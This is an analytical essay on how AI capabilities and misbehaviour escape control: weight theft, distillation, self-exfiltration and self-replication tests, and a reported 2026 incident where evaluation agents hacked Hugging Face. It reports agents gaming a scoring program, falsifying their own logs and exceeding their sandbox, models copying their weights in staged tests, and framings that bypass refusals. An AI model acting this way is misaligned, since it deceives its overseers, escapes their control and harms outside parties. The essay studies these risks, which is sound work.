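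Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them on. A trillion weights at one byte each barely fit in the fast memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Most hobbyists can't afford to buy such a server, but people can rent one by the hour. RAND cited an estimate that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, an attacker could generate 10 million tokens for under $50.

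At the same price, a large operation of 10,000 agents, each generating a million tokens a day, would cost about $50,000 a day, or $18 million a year. The estimate is rough because it dates from 2024, current models have different costs, and a thief would probably run them less efficiently than a large company. But it shows that computing power mainly limits how much a thief can do at once.

The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. RAND thinks a thief might be able to work this out from the weights. The architecture is also easier to steal than the weights, because it is much smaller and many more employees know it. Engineers then have to get the model running and give it a harness, and they can adapt software written for open-weight models to do this. A competent criminal group could probably manage all this, and could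 remove the model's refusals as easily as anyone else who has the weights.

So stealing the weights is harder than using them. If the companies' assessments are right, only governments, sophisticated insiders and perhaps a few exceptional criminal groups can steal the weights of the best models today. A government would probably keep them to itself. But a thief who sold or published the file would pass it to people who could never have stolen it, and they would need only the chips to run it. The theft can then become a public release that nobody has tested or prepared for.

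The advantage of stealing a model would be temporary, because open-weight models catch up. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking, which suggests roughly how long a stolen model would give attackers abilities they couldn't get from a model they could download. If open models fell further behind, theft would become more valuable.

### Copying a model through its answers

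Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, allows ability to leave a company while the weights stay put. The copier sends the original model many prompts, x₁ to xₙ, and collects its answers, y₁ to yₙ. It then adjusts the weights of its own model, φ, to make

−Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ, φ)

as small as possible, where q is the probability that the copier's model gives to each answer. The sum shrinks as that model becomes more likely to answer as the original did. Developers routinely do this with their own models, to make smaller and cheaper versions.

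Limits on outgoing data hardly affect copying through outputs. A billion tokens of text take up about 4 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection carries in 32 seconds and a 10-megabit connection in under an hour. The company also cannot stop sending answers, since it sells them.

| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the company | About a terabyte for a trillion weights | About 4 gigabytes per billion tokens |
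| What the recipient needs | Chips to run the model | A model of its own, and chips to train it |
| Abilities obtained | All of them, including any not yet discovered | Mainly those that the collected answers display |
| Trained refusals | Arrive with the file, but are removable | Arrive only if the training examples include them |

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on a very large scale. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and call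 DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring this data.

The advisory also alleges that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They allegedly sent other requests through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide a customer's location, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. They particularly wanted the models' written reasoning, which shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

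The most important accusation here comes from the agencies, which allege that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, a closed model, to train Kimi K3. Moonshot later published K3's weights. If the agencies are right, some of a closed model's ability ended up in public weights without anyone stealing anything from Anthropic's servers. But the allegation does not quantify "significant" or establish how much weaker K3 would have been without the data.

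Some details in the advisory are puzzling. It dates DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025, among the models DeepSeek copied. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. These errors don't refute the main charge, which American companies have also made. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have a commercial interest in the matter, accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation earlier in the year.

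Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the accusation, urging the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributing China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Mao also called for the two countries to cooperate more on AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the reporter's questions.

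The agencies recommend that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Altering answers could hurt honest customers whom a company mistakes for copiers. Anthropic has instead tried to make its outputs less useful for training. It shows summaries in place of the model's full reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases many of the remarks Fable 5 makes between tool uses. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts. Those models gained clearly less in programming and hacking than they would have without the defences, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who deliberately try to get around them.

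Distillation is consistent with premise 1, because the copied ability ends up in the weights of the copier's model. It is harder to reconcile with premise 3, which treats the departure of the weights as the way danger escapes, since a perfectly guarded file would not have prevented what the agencies describe. Knowledge of how to build better models can also leak without the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that some of the methods behind a better model can be passed on in a brief conversation, and identifies 44 ways attackers could obtain this kind of knowledge.

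Copying through outputs also affects the argument's conclusion, because good behaviour need not be copied along with ability. A company that collects only programming sessions gives its own model few refusals to imitate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April that distillation can strip out guardrails. Axios quotes him on guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which are not the ones that matter most for catastrophes. Hidden bad tendencies may also not transfer, since subliminal learning depended on the two models sharing a base. Defenders of the weights argument can reply that the copier has become a developer and must align its own model. That is consistent with their conclusion, but it means that one company's alignment work gives little protection against a careless imitator.

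External safeguards can still reduce what a copier gets. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, but it runs behind broader filters on dangerous subjects. Someone who distils Fable 5 should collect fewer answers about hacking or pathogens than the weights could produce. But the filters cannot remove the programming skill that customers pay for, and some hacking ability probably comes with it.

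### US rules on weights and access

American export law has also moved from controlling files to controlling who can use a model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies would have needed permission to send the weights of certain closed models to many countries. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and set security conditions for storing the most advanced ones abroad. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries had broad exemptions.

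The rule did not cover open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open ones. This exemption resembles the reasoning about marginal risk, since guarding a file achieves little if anyone can download a better one. But the rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Department of Commerce said it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

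Thirteen months later, on 12 June 2026, the same department went much further and ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government seemed worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique find only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order had not followed a fair and transparent process.

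According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was legally new in two ways. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also counted remote use of the model as an export, although its published guidance had advised since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented.

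On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The two products have the same weights but different filters and customers, so the government was regulating access. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and DW reported that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day.

The government's reported concern was misuse by customers, and Anthropic's statement does not mention distillation. Such an order can also interrupt distillation, because nobody can collect new answers from a model that is switched off. But the order cannot recover answers already collected, and it works only while the developer controls every copy of the weights.

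## Models that move or copy their own weights

Public release and theft both need a person to move the weights, but a model that can operate computers might copy its own weights to machines its developer does not control, which is called self-exfiltration. In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that developers should test for this ability. He grouped it with abilities that people were already starting to measure, such as helping with biological weapons and finding security flaws.

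His reason was that a model with this ability could leave its developer's control. A well-aligned model might never do so, but the developer would have to rely on the model being aligned, whereas before it could respond to a bad tendency by switching the model off and retraining it.

### Three events that people call "escape"

People use the word "escape" for events that leave the developer in very different positions.

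| Event | Where the weights are afterwards | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: an agent acts outside its permitted area | Still on the developer's computers | The developer, once it notices |
| Local copying: a model duplicates its files on a machine it already controls | On the same machine, twice | Whoever runs the machine |
| Self-exfiltration: a model moves its weights to computers its developer cannot reach | On the developer's computers and elsewhere | The developer can stop only the original |

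*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an escape. The attack was a breakout, not self-exfiltration, in which a model moves or copies its own weights out of its developer's control. Only self-exfiltration leaves the developer unable to shut the model down.

A breakout doesn't easily turn into self-exfiltration, because an agent usually runs on different computers from its weights. A LessWrong discussion of the July incident, *but have the weights left the server*, explains the usual arrangement. One computer holds the weights and produces the model's replies. A second runs the harness, which passes messages back and forth. A third runs the agent's code. An agent that takes over the third computer can do a lot of damage, but it has no more access to the weights than a paying customer. Developers also tend to guard the computer that holds the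 weights much more heavily.

Some cases fall in between. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the harness could leave while the weights stayed. With stolen credentials, it could keep sending requests to the developer's servers from somewhere else. A model might also start an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company. The developer can still stop either one by cancelling the credentials or shutting down the server, but it has to know about the problem first.

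METR examined the second possibility in a 2026 study of four AI companies. According to Robert Wiblin, the study found that agents at all four could start "minimal rogue deployments" but were too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage yet.

### Early tests

To survive outside, a model would have to obtain its weights, obtain computing power and run a working copy on it, earn enough money to keep paying for the computing power, and withstand attempts to remove it. AISI built the RepliBench tests around these stages in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from that December gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and keeping their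 access.

RepliBench is relevant to self-exfiltration, but it tests the stages separately and in simplified form. If a model succeeded at each of four stages 60% of the time, and success at one had no effect on the others, it would complete all four in 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of attempts. Real conditions would probably lower that figure, since the model would also have to stay undetected throughout. A model that failed without attracting attention could try again, which would raise its overall chance of success. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not establish that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

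In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told agents to replicate themselves on the machine they were running on. They counted a trial as a success if a separate copy was working at the end. An agent based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials, and one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 in five. Neither model refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the agent shut down the server running its own model after identifying a possible conflict between programs.

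The models copied themselves locally, and the researchers had given each agent control of the machine and a folder containing its own program and weights. The experiment therefore tested whether the models could do the installation work. It is weak evidence about whether a model could take weights from a guarded data centre, the scenario most readers of the title would have imagined. In one further trial, a copy kept running after the original was shut down, but only because the researchers had added code instructing the agent to replicate when someone tried to stop it.

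In a follow-up by the same group, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 32 models to put a working copy of themselves on a separate target device. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as model size increased from 14 billion to 123 billion weights. The files did move this time, but the agents had permission to use the target, and the researchers simulated the devices on a single physical server for safety.

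### Copying onto hacked computers

The most informative test so far removed that permission. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., May 2026), Palisade Research told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and get the copy running. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so they copied Qwen's.

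| Model | Success rate when it attempted the task | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The middle column is the better measure of capability, because the last column also reflects the models' tendency to refuse these prompts. Refusals made a large difference to GPT-5.4's results, but Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently and that describing the task as a competition or a safety test could bypass their refusals. Developers have since replaced all the closed models in the table, and the newer ones would probably do better.

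In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on one machine, then left it alone. It broke into a second machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same on a third machine, and the next copy did so on a fourth. The machines were on three continents and had different security flaws. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes per copy, and ended only because the researchers stopped it.

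The targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw, no defences such as intrusion detection, and login details stored where real web applications rarely keep them. The agents also knew which machine to attack, so they did not have to search the internet for one with suitable chips. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck in practice.

A more basic limitation is that the agents copied Qwen, whose weights are public. Its developer had already lost control of them, so another copy changes little in that respect. Claude and GPT showed that they could install somebody else's model on a hacked computer, but they did not have to get their own weights out of Anthropic or OpenAI, as a leading closed model would have to do to exfiltrate itself. The test is therefore good evidence about what a model could do once it was outside, but provides little evidence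 about how it would get there.

### Whether models try

All of those agents were following instructions. Most evidence about what models do without instructions comes from staged situations. In a 2024 test, OpenAI's o1 model found planted memos, supposedly from its developers, that described it as misaligned and due for replacement. It tried to copy what appeared to be its weights in 2% of cases, according to the passage Willison quotes in *OpenAI o1 System Card*. Air and colleagues cite a much higher rate for Claude 3 Opus, which took the chance to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in a control condition was 0.5%.

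These are old models, and the researchers designed the situations to bring out the behaviour. The contrast with the control condition suggests that the models were following a conditional rule more than pursuing a persistent goal of escaping. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations.

Copying can also be a sensible way to do an assigned job, since cloud services routinely start extra copies of a program when demand rises. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents operate an AI service while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down. An agent that starts more copies might be protecting itself or just keeping the service running, and its actions would look much the same in either case.

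In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model was unlikely to try to exfiltrate itself. If it did try, Anthropic thought it would most likely be as an extreme workaround for an obstacle in a long task. Anthropic also expected that keeping an outside operation going undetected would be near or beyond the limits of the model's abilities.

The report also rates how much each consideration reduces the risk. It rates the model's lack of propensity and the limited harm a copy could do outside as "moderate", but internal monitoring and the security of the weights as only "weak". Anthropic's reassurance about self-exfiltration therefore depends more on what the model is like than on the barriers around it, as Leike described. The report adds that even an unsuccessful rogue copy would be a problem, because criminals might steal the weights from wherever the model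 had put them.

Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The new rating appears in the system card (the technical document published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which attributes the change to incidents during hacking evaluations. Those incidents make it harder to rule out unexpected behaviour, but they are not evidence that a model has tried to take its weights.

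### Whether copies could pay their way

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considered what might happen after a model's weights got out, whether through release, theft or the model's own actions. It described agents that would earn money, perhaps by fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves. Such a population can grow only if the average copy earns more than its computing costs and new copies appear faster than people shut down old ones. METR found no decisive barrier to agents replicating this way on a large scale.

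Both conditions fit into one equation. Let N be the number of copies today, r what each earns per day, c what its computing costs per day, F the cost of setting up a new copy, and s the share of copies that people shut down each day. If the copies spend all their profit on expansion, the number tomorrow is

N × (1 + (r − c)/F − s).

Air and colleagues put the rent of a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50, c is $36 a day. Suppose that each copy earns $54 a day and that a new one costs $360 to set up, mostly rent paid in advance. The daily profit of $18 is then 5% of the cost of a new copy, so without any shutdowns the population grows by 5% a day. Starting from 100 copies, the results after 90 days are:

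| Share shut down each day | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 8,070 |
| 3% | about 590 |
| 5% | 100 |
| 8% | about 6 |

The earnings and set-up cost are invented, and no published test has established what an independent model could earn. If earnings were below $36, the copies could not pay their rent and would stop running even if no one shut them down. But the example shows how sensitive growth is to shutdown efforts. Authorities would only have to remove copies faster than the profits could replace them, even if they never found every copy.

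It also assumes that each copy earns the same amount no matter how many copies there are, which is unrealistic. If all the copies together could earn only $10 million a year, rent alone would limit them to about 760 copies, and shutting down 3% of them a day would lower that limit to about 585.

Hacked computers would cost nothing to rent. With a copying time of about an hour, the number of copies could double every hour until the supply of vulnerable machines with suitable chips ran out. That would happen long before the population reached 16 million, which it would otherwise pass within a day. Owners would also reclaim their machines, though perhaps slowly, since Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion.

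Since METR's analysis, models have become much better at the technical steps of autonomous replication, and smaller models that run on cheaper hardware can now do them. Yet companies have stopped treating the ability as a trigger for stricter precautions. As Air and colleagues recount, it was originally a reason for Anthropic to adopt its third level of safeguards. In 2024 the company made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed autonomous replication from its safeguard thresholds. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category that no longer holds up a release. These decisions are harder to defend because the ability has improved since 2024.

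### Hardware, money and the lack of a known case

The best models are much harder to host than Qwen3.6-27B. Air and colleagues give a rate of $5 to $8 an hour for two powerful chips. At that rate, the eight-chip server needed for a model with a trillion weights would cost $480 to $768 a day, or 13 to 21 times as much as in the example. One server can run many agents at once, which spreads the cost, but few computers on the internet could hold such a model.

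One reply is that hardware gets cheaper and small models get better. Another is that a capable model could set up a smaller model outside and give it instructions instead of moving itself. Something like this happened in Palisade's test, where Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that Qwen's weights were on Hugging Face and downloaded them without anyone suggesting it. But by premises 1 and 2, a copy of Qwen has Qwen's abilities and tendencies, whoever wrote its instructions. It might still do harm, though no more than a criminal could do with the same download. The spread of more capable models would matter more, but for now they can't spread as easily.

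Paying for chips is another obstacle, because payments leave traces. It may be hard to stop agents from committing fraud online, but they would have to spend the proceeds at the fairly few companies that rent out or sell powerful chips. Those companies can check their customers, and the purchases become more visible as the number of copies grows. Even if governments could not eliminate such a population, they might keep it small, with far fewer chips than the companies and agencies working against it.

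Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research grade loss of control by how severe it is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as with human extinction. A few hundred copies of a mid-sized model living off fraud would probably count as deviation, or as bounded loss of control if removing them proved very expensive. To cause strict loss of control, they would need abilities that today's small models lack, or resources that the payment problem makes hard to get.

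There also seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a model moving its own weights out of its developer's control. The main dispute in *but have the weights left the server* was how reassuring this is. The post argued that after every breakout the developer should have to demonstrate that no copy is running elsewhere, and noted that OpenAI had taken days to notice the July breakout. A sceptical commenter replied that nothing suggested the weights had moved, and that an agent going through OpenAI's own systems to reach them would have set off many more alarms than one attacking outsiders. The sceptic is probably right about July, but the post's demand is still reasonable because outsiders can't see the developer's logs and have to rely on its word.

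A philosophical objection is that copied weights may not amount to an escaped agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that an agent with coherent goals may need its memory or context as well as its weights. Even if the weights were enough, the agent's goals might be about itself in particular, so that a copy would be a separate agent whose success would not matter to the original. This makes it less certain that copies would work together, or that a model would have a reason to make them. But the developer cannot switch off the copy, whether or not it counts as the same agent.

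The objection matters for what the copy would do next. If a model tried to leave because of something unusual in its context, a copy started elsewhere without that context might have no reason to continue. Anthropic's risk report relied partly on this, and expected that a serious incident would need a further trigger to make the newly independent model cooperate. A model with a stable aim of its own would not need that trigger.

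## Whether a capable agent could defeat the safeguards around it

Premise 4 covers breakouts such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which do not require the weights to go anywhere. It holds that a capable enough agent could defeat external safeguards even where they are in place, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. Developers build each safeguard to stop opponents up to some assumed level of ability.
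2. Future agents may exceed that level.
3. Some of those agents will have a motive to get past the safeguards.
4. One failure may be enough, if nobody can undo it.

The premise is easy to grant in the abstract because it refers to an agent that is "capable enough", and one can imagine such an agent for any safeguard. People disagree about whether agents will overtake safeguards that developers are also improving, and about whether an agent that got past them could do anything lasting. Step 3 depends on premise 2, since an agent with no reason to get past a barrier won't try to, however capable it is.

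### Bostrom's two kinds of control

The best-known version of the argument is in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that greatly outperform people at nearly every mental task. Bostrom divided the ways of controlling such a machine into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control includes sealing the machine off from the outside world, keeping it weak, and shutting it down automatically at signs of danger. He thought these methods could help for a time, but that people would eventually have to master motivation selection unless they meant to keep the machine sealed off forever.

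One of Bostrom's reasons was that a completely sealed machine is useless. Its owners will want at least to read its answers, and a machine that is good at persuasion can then influence the reader. Tests of its behaviour may not reveal the danger either. A machine with bad aims that understood its position would cooperate while weak and stop once it was strong enough to succeed, which he called a "treacherous turn". He also argued that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so step 3 doesn't require malice.

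Bostrom was reasoning about an imagined machine, years before anyone built a large language model, so his book gives no evidence about how far an agent's ability must exceed the safeguards around it before they fail. His division also differs from the one between a model's weights and their setting.

| | Outside the weights | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Limits what the model can do | Isolation, access rules, automatic shutdown | Leaving hazardous texts out of the training data |
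| Shapes what the model tends to do | A system prompt telling it to stay within bounds | Training it to refuse, or to stop when a task is impossible |

OpenAI could cut its agents' rate of attacks as much as a hundredfold by changing the harness and prompt, so developers can evidently influence what a model tries to do from outside as well as through training. Even if Bostrom is right that limits on ability will fail, showing that only the weights can make a model behave well requires a further argument. The obvious one is that a prompt works only on a model that has learned to follow it.

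### What the halting problem proves

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues published *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, whose title sounds like a proof of premise 4. Their argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

1. Suppose there is a program, Harm, that always answers correctly whether running any given program on any given input would hurt people.
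2. Take a harmless program T and an input I. Write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something that hurts people.
3. The new program hurts people exactly when T stops.
4. Harm's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T, so Harm cannot exist.

The reasoning is sound, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer about every possible program. A developer has a particular agent to check and can err on the side of caution. The theorem allows a checker that returns "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and the developer could block everything except "safe". This would block many harmless actions too, which is a milder form of Bostrom's problem with sealed machines. A time limit also removes Turing's obstacle, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million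 steps by running it for that long. Predicting what the program's output would do to people remains hard for other reasons.

The proof also doesn't depend on the program being intelligent, and T could be ten lines long. Similar proofs rule out a perfect detector of computer viruses, but imperfect ones still provide a good deal of protection.

The theorem also does not favour alignment over containment. Replacing "hurts people" with "pursues an aim that nobody intended" in the proof shows that no program can check every model for misaligned goals. The paper's result is useful but much weaker than its title. It shows that any checker that always answers yes or no will be wrong about some programs, so its designer has to choose between false alarms and misses.

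### The arithmetic of layers

In practice, developers stack several imperfect safeguards, such as isolation, a filter and a monitor. Suppose that there are three, that each misses 10% of attempts to get past it, and that a miss by one has no bearing on whether the others miss. The share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 10 succeed.

Nearly all of this protection comes from the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that a share q of attempts hits a weakness that all three layers have in common, so that every layer misses them. If each layer still misses 10% of attempts overall, it must miss a share p = (0.1 − q)/(1 − q) of the rest. The total that gets through is then

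q + (1 − q)p³.

| Share of attempts that hit a common weakness | Attempts that succeed, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 20 |
| 1% | 107 |
| 5% | 501 |
| 10% | 1,000 |

In the last row, three layers protect no better than one. But someone who tested each layer separately would measure the same 10% failure rate in every row, and might report that the whole system stops 99.9% of attempts.

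Layers can share a weakness because they run on the same software, have the same administrators, or use the same AI model. METR encountered the problem of a shared model when it investigated the July attack with the safety research group Redwood Research. The records were so long that the investigators had AI agents read most of them, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific sign that the model was lying, but could not rule it out. A developer that uses one model as both worker and monitor runs the same risk, because whatever leads the worker to misbehave may also lead the monitor to excuse it.

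Miss rates are also less stable than assumed in the calculation. Testers measure them on the attempts they think of, but an agent that learns from its failures, or from other agents' successes, will concentrate on the kinds of attempts the layers miss most often.

If three independent layers of safeguards each miss 10% of an agent's attempts, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three, and 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But every attempt that a layer catches warns the developer. If staff stop everything at the first warning, the agent can succeed only if its first attempt does, so its chance stays at about 0.1%. In this example, responding to warnings reduces the risk more than 600-fold, while adding a fourth independent layer of the same quality would reduce it less than sevenfold, to about 9.5%.

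### What happened in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents getting past real safeguards. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

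OpenAI had several chances to notice beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a hacking evaluation; they advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service |
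| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations with new protections |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 19 July | An alert about a different part of the agents' activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |

About eight days passed between the start of the break-in and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. By then the victim had already found the intrusion and made it public.

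OpenAI ran these evaluations without several of the safeguards it uses for its products. It turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The agents also ran without the product's system prompt and without a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's systems for monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

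OpenAI later tested its monitoring on records of the attack and reports that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is a good reason to think the attack was preventable, though the test was easier than detecting a live attack. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to get better at spotting this kind of behaviour in its reviews of past runs, and a monitor usually does best on a case its designers have studied.

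An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. The staff who investigated the 27 June alert correctly traced it to the evaluation and the message board, then let the run continue. OpenAI has since told staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The agents defeated the isolation OpenAI built to hold them, which supports the first two steps of the argument. But many of the safeguards were switched off, so the agents did not defeat the full set.

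The attack also showed that a single agent's ability is a poor measure of what safeguards must withstand. METR found that, partly through the self-sacrificing experiments described earlier, the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A developer that tests one agent at a time and then runs tens of thousands at once may make its safeguards too weak.

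### What the agents were after

METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, mainly to help fool the scoring program. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, but METR understood that it was not built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

The agents were simply trying to pass the evaluation. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task and a large budget kept looking for other ways to pass.

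The agents did not need to attack anyone. According to Redwood Research's summary of the joint investigation, they found a way to work out the answers to all their tasks within about four hours. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI had not switched on. Unlike Bostrom's imagined machine, these agents were rather poor at judging whether breaking into computers was worth doing, though they were very good at it.

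Many of the agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified entries. The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scoring program, and agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The attack is therefore little evidence of how safeguards would perform against agents that were trying to hide from their developer, but it shows that agents making little effort to hide from people could still go unnoticed for more than a week.

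METR also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Alignment, security or management

People have drawn three lessons from these facts. Many AI safety researchers saw the attack mainly as a failure of alignment. Astral Codex Ten called it a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. If that is right, patching the isolation won't remove the motive, and the next model will be more capable when it tries something similar.

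Security specialists mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) largely agree, arguing in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. They also think the attack supports their expectation that dangerous behaviour will be discovered early, while agents are still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they have done.

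They do not think control is a solved problem, however. As agents improve, they write, people will be able to control them only by investing enough in better methods. They also acknowledge that their earlier work was too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release.

The third lesson concerns the people in charge. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling agents misaligned or rogue, and to treating safety as a property of a model. In their view, a model's outputs result from decisions that people made, and calling agents rogue could help OpenAI defend itself in investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several states. They count 64 days between the first warning in May and 29 July,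 when OpenAI shut down the last running version of the research model. They find no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable.

Their timeline wrongly lists some 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the alert of 27 June. METR counted those on a later message board, which an agent set up on 8 July, so the figures don't show what OpenAI's staff overlooked in June. The criticism is stronger for 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days after learning that agents had taken over one of its internal services.

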